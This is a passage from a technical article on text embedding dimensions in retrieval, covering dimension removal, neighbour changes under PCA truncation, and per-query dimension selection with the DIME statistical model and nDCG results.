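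The gains from removing degrading dimensions have a similar problem, because Takeshita and colleagues apparently chose the dimensions and scored the result on the same queries. When two documents nearly tie, deleting the dimensions that happened to favour the wrong one will correct their order. A fair test would choose the dimensions on half of the queries and measure the gain on the other half. The 2022 study of index compression searched greedily for the best dimensions to drop, but this was only slightly better than dropping random ones, and only in some cases. That would be surprising if a third or more of the dimensions were truly harmful.

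E5-Mistral is an exception. It has 19 dimensions whose removal raises the score far more than removing the others does, and 12 of them are also outliers. The 19 dimensions make up less than 0.5% of the embedding.

### Neighbours change more than scores do

In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) used PCA to reduce the 384-dimensional embeddings of a small encoder and searched a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. They found that many of the texts' nearest neighbours changed, which suggests that truncation does not keep scores high by preserving the whole arrangement of embeddings.

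| Dimensions kept | Share of nearest neighbours lost | Fall in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22% | 0.034 |
| 32 | 51% | 0.192 |

At 128 dimensions, more than a fifth of the neighbours had changed, but the retrieval score had fallen only slightly. The relevant documents mostly kept their places while others around them moved, as the calculation with large leads predicts.

Loganathan and colleagues also looked for properties that predict which items keep their neighbours. One was contrast, the difference between an item's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours and to the next twenty. Items with higher contrast kept more neighbours in all eight settings, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 after controlling for other properties. This also favours the account based on leads. But the gap between an item's nearest and second-nearest neighbours had no consistent effect, so a clear lead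 over one competitor isn't enough to predict this.

Another strong predictor was the share of an item's squared length that lies in the directions PCA keeps. This share depends on how unevenly the embeddings fill the space, so redundancy matters here too.

### Harmful for one query, useful for another

A dimension can harm individual searches without being harmful overall. In the example with a lead of 5 standard deviations, each dimension favours the wrong document in 44% of comparisons. Several retrieval methods try to identify the harmful dimensions for each query. *ECLIPSE* (2024) uses documents that are probably irrelevant, and *Learning to Select* (2026) trains a predictor on queries with labelled documents.

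D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of DIME*, gave this approach a simple statistical model. They treat the query's value in dimension $i$ as a true signal $\theta_i$ plus random noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$. Keeping the dimension adds an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, and setting it to zero adds $\theta_i^2$. It is therefore best to keep a dimension only if

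$$\theta_i^2 > \varepsilon^2$$

With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a dimension with a signal of 0.3 is worth keeping, because dropping it adds a squared error of 0.09 and keeping it adds an expected 0.01. A dimension with a signal of 0.05 is better dropped, because its squared signal is only 0.0025. The method estimates the squared signal, $\theta_i^2$, by multiplying the query's value in that dimension by the corresponding value in a document that is probably relevant, which can be an early search result or a text written by a language model.

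The table gives nDCG@10 on the TREC Deep Learning 2019 benchmark for three encoders, with the average share of dimensions kept in brackets.

| Encoder | All dimensions | Chosen with early search results | Chosen with a generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 0.645 | 0.650 (93%) | 0.656 (94%) |
| Contriever | 0.677 | 0.695 (53%) | 0.741 (59%) |
| TAS-B | 0.719 | 0.738 (51%) | 0.766 (54%) |

Contriever retrieved better with about half of its dimensions when the method chose them separately for each query. When Takeshita and colleagues removed the same random half for every query, Contriever lost 12.7% of its retrieval score. Part of the gain from choosing per query may come from the extra document, which adds information that the query lacks.

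Embeddings may also contain harmful directions that don't line up with any single dimension. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) halved the dimensionality of a small language model's embeddings in several ways. Keeping the first half or a random half of the dimensions lowered the scores, while filtering out a selected set of directions raised them above the full embedding's scores.
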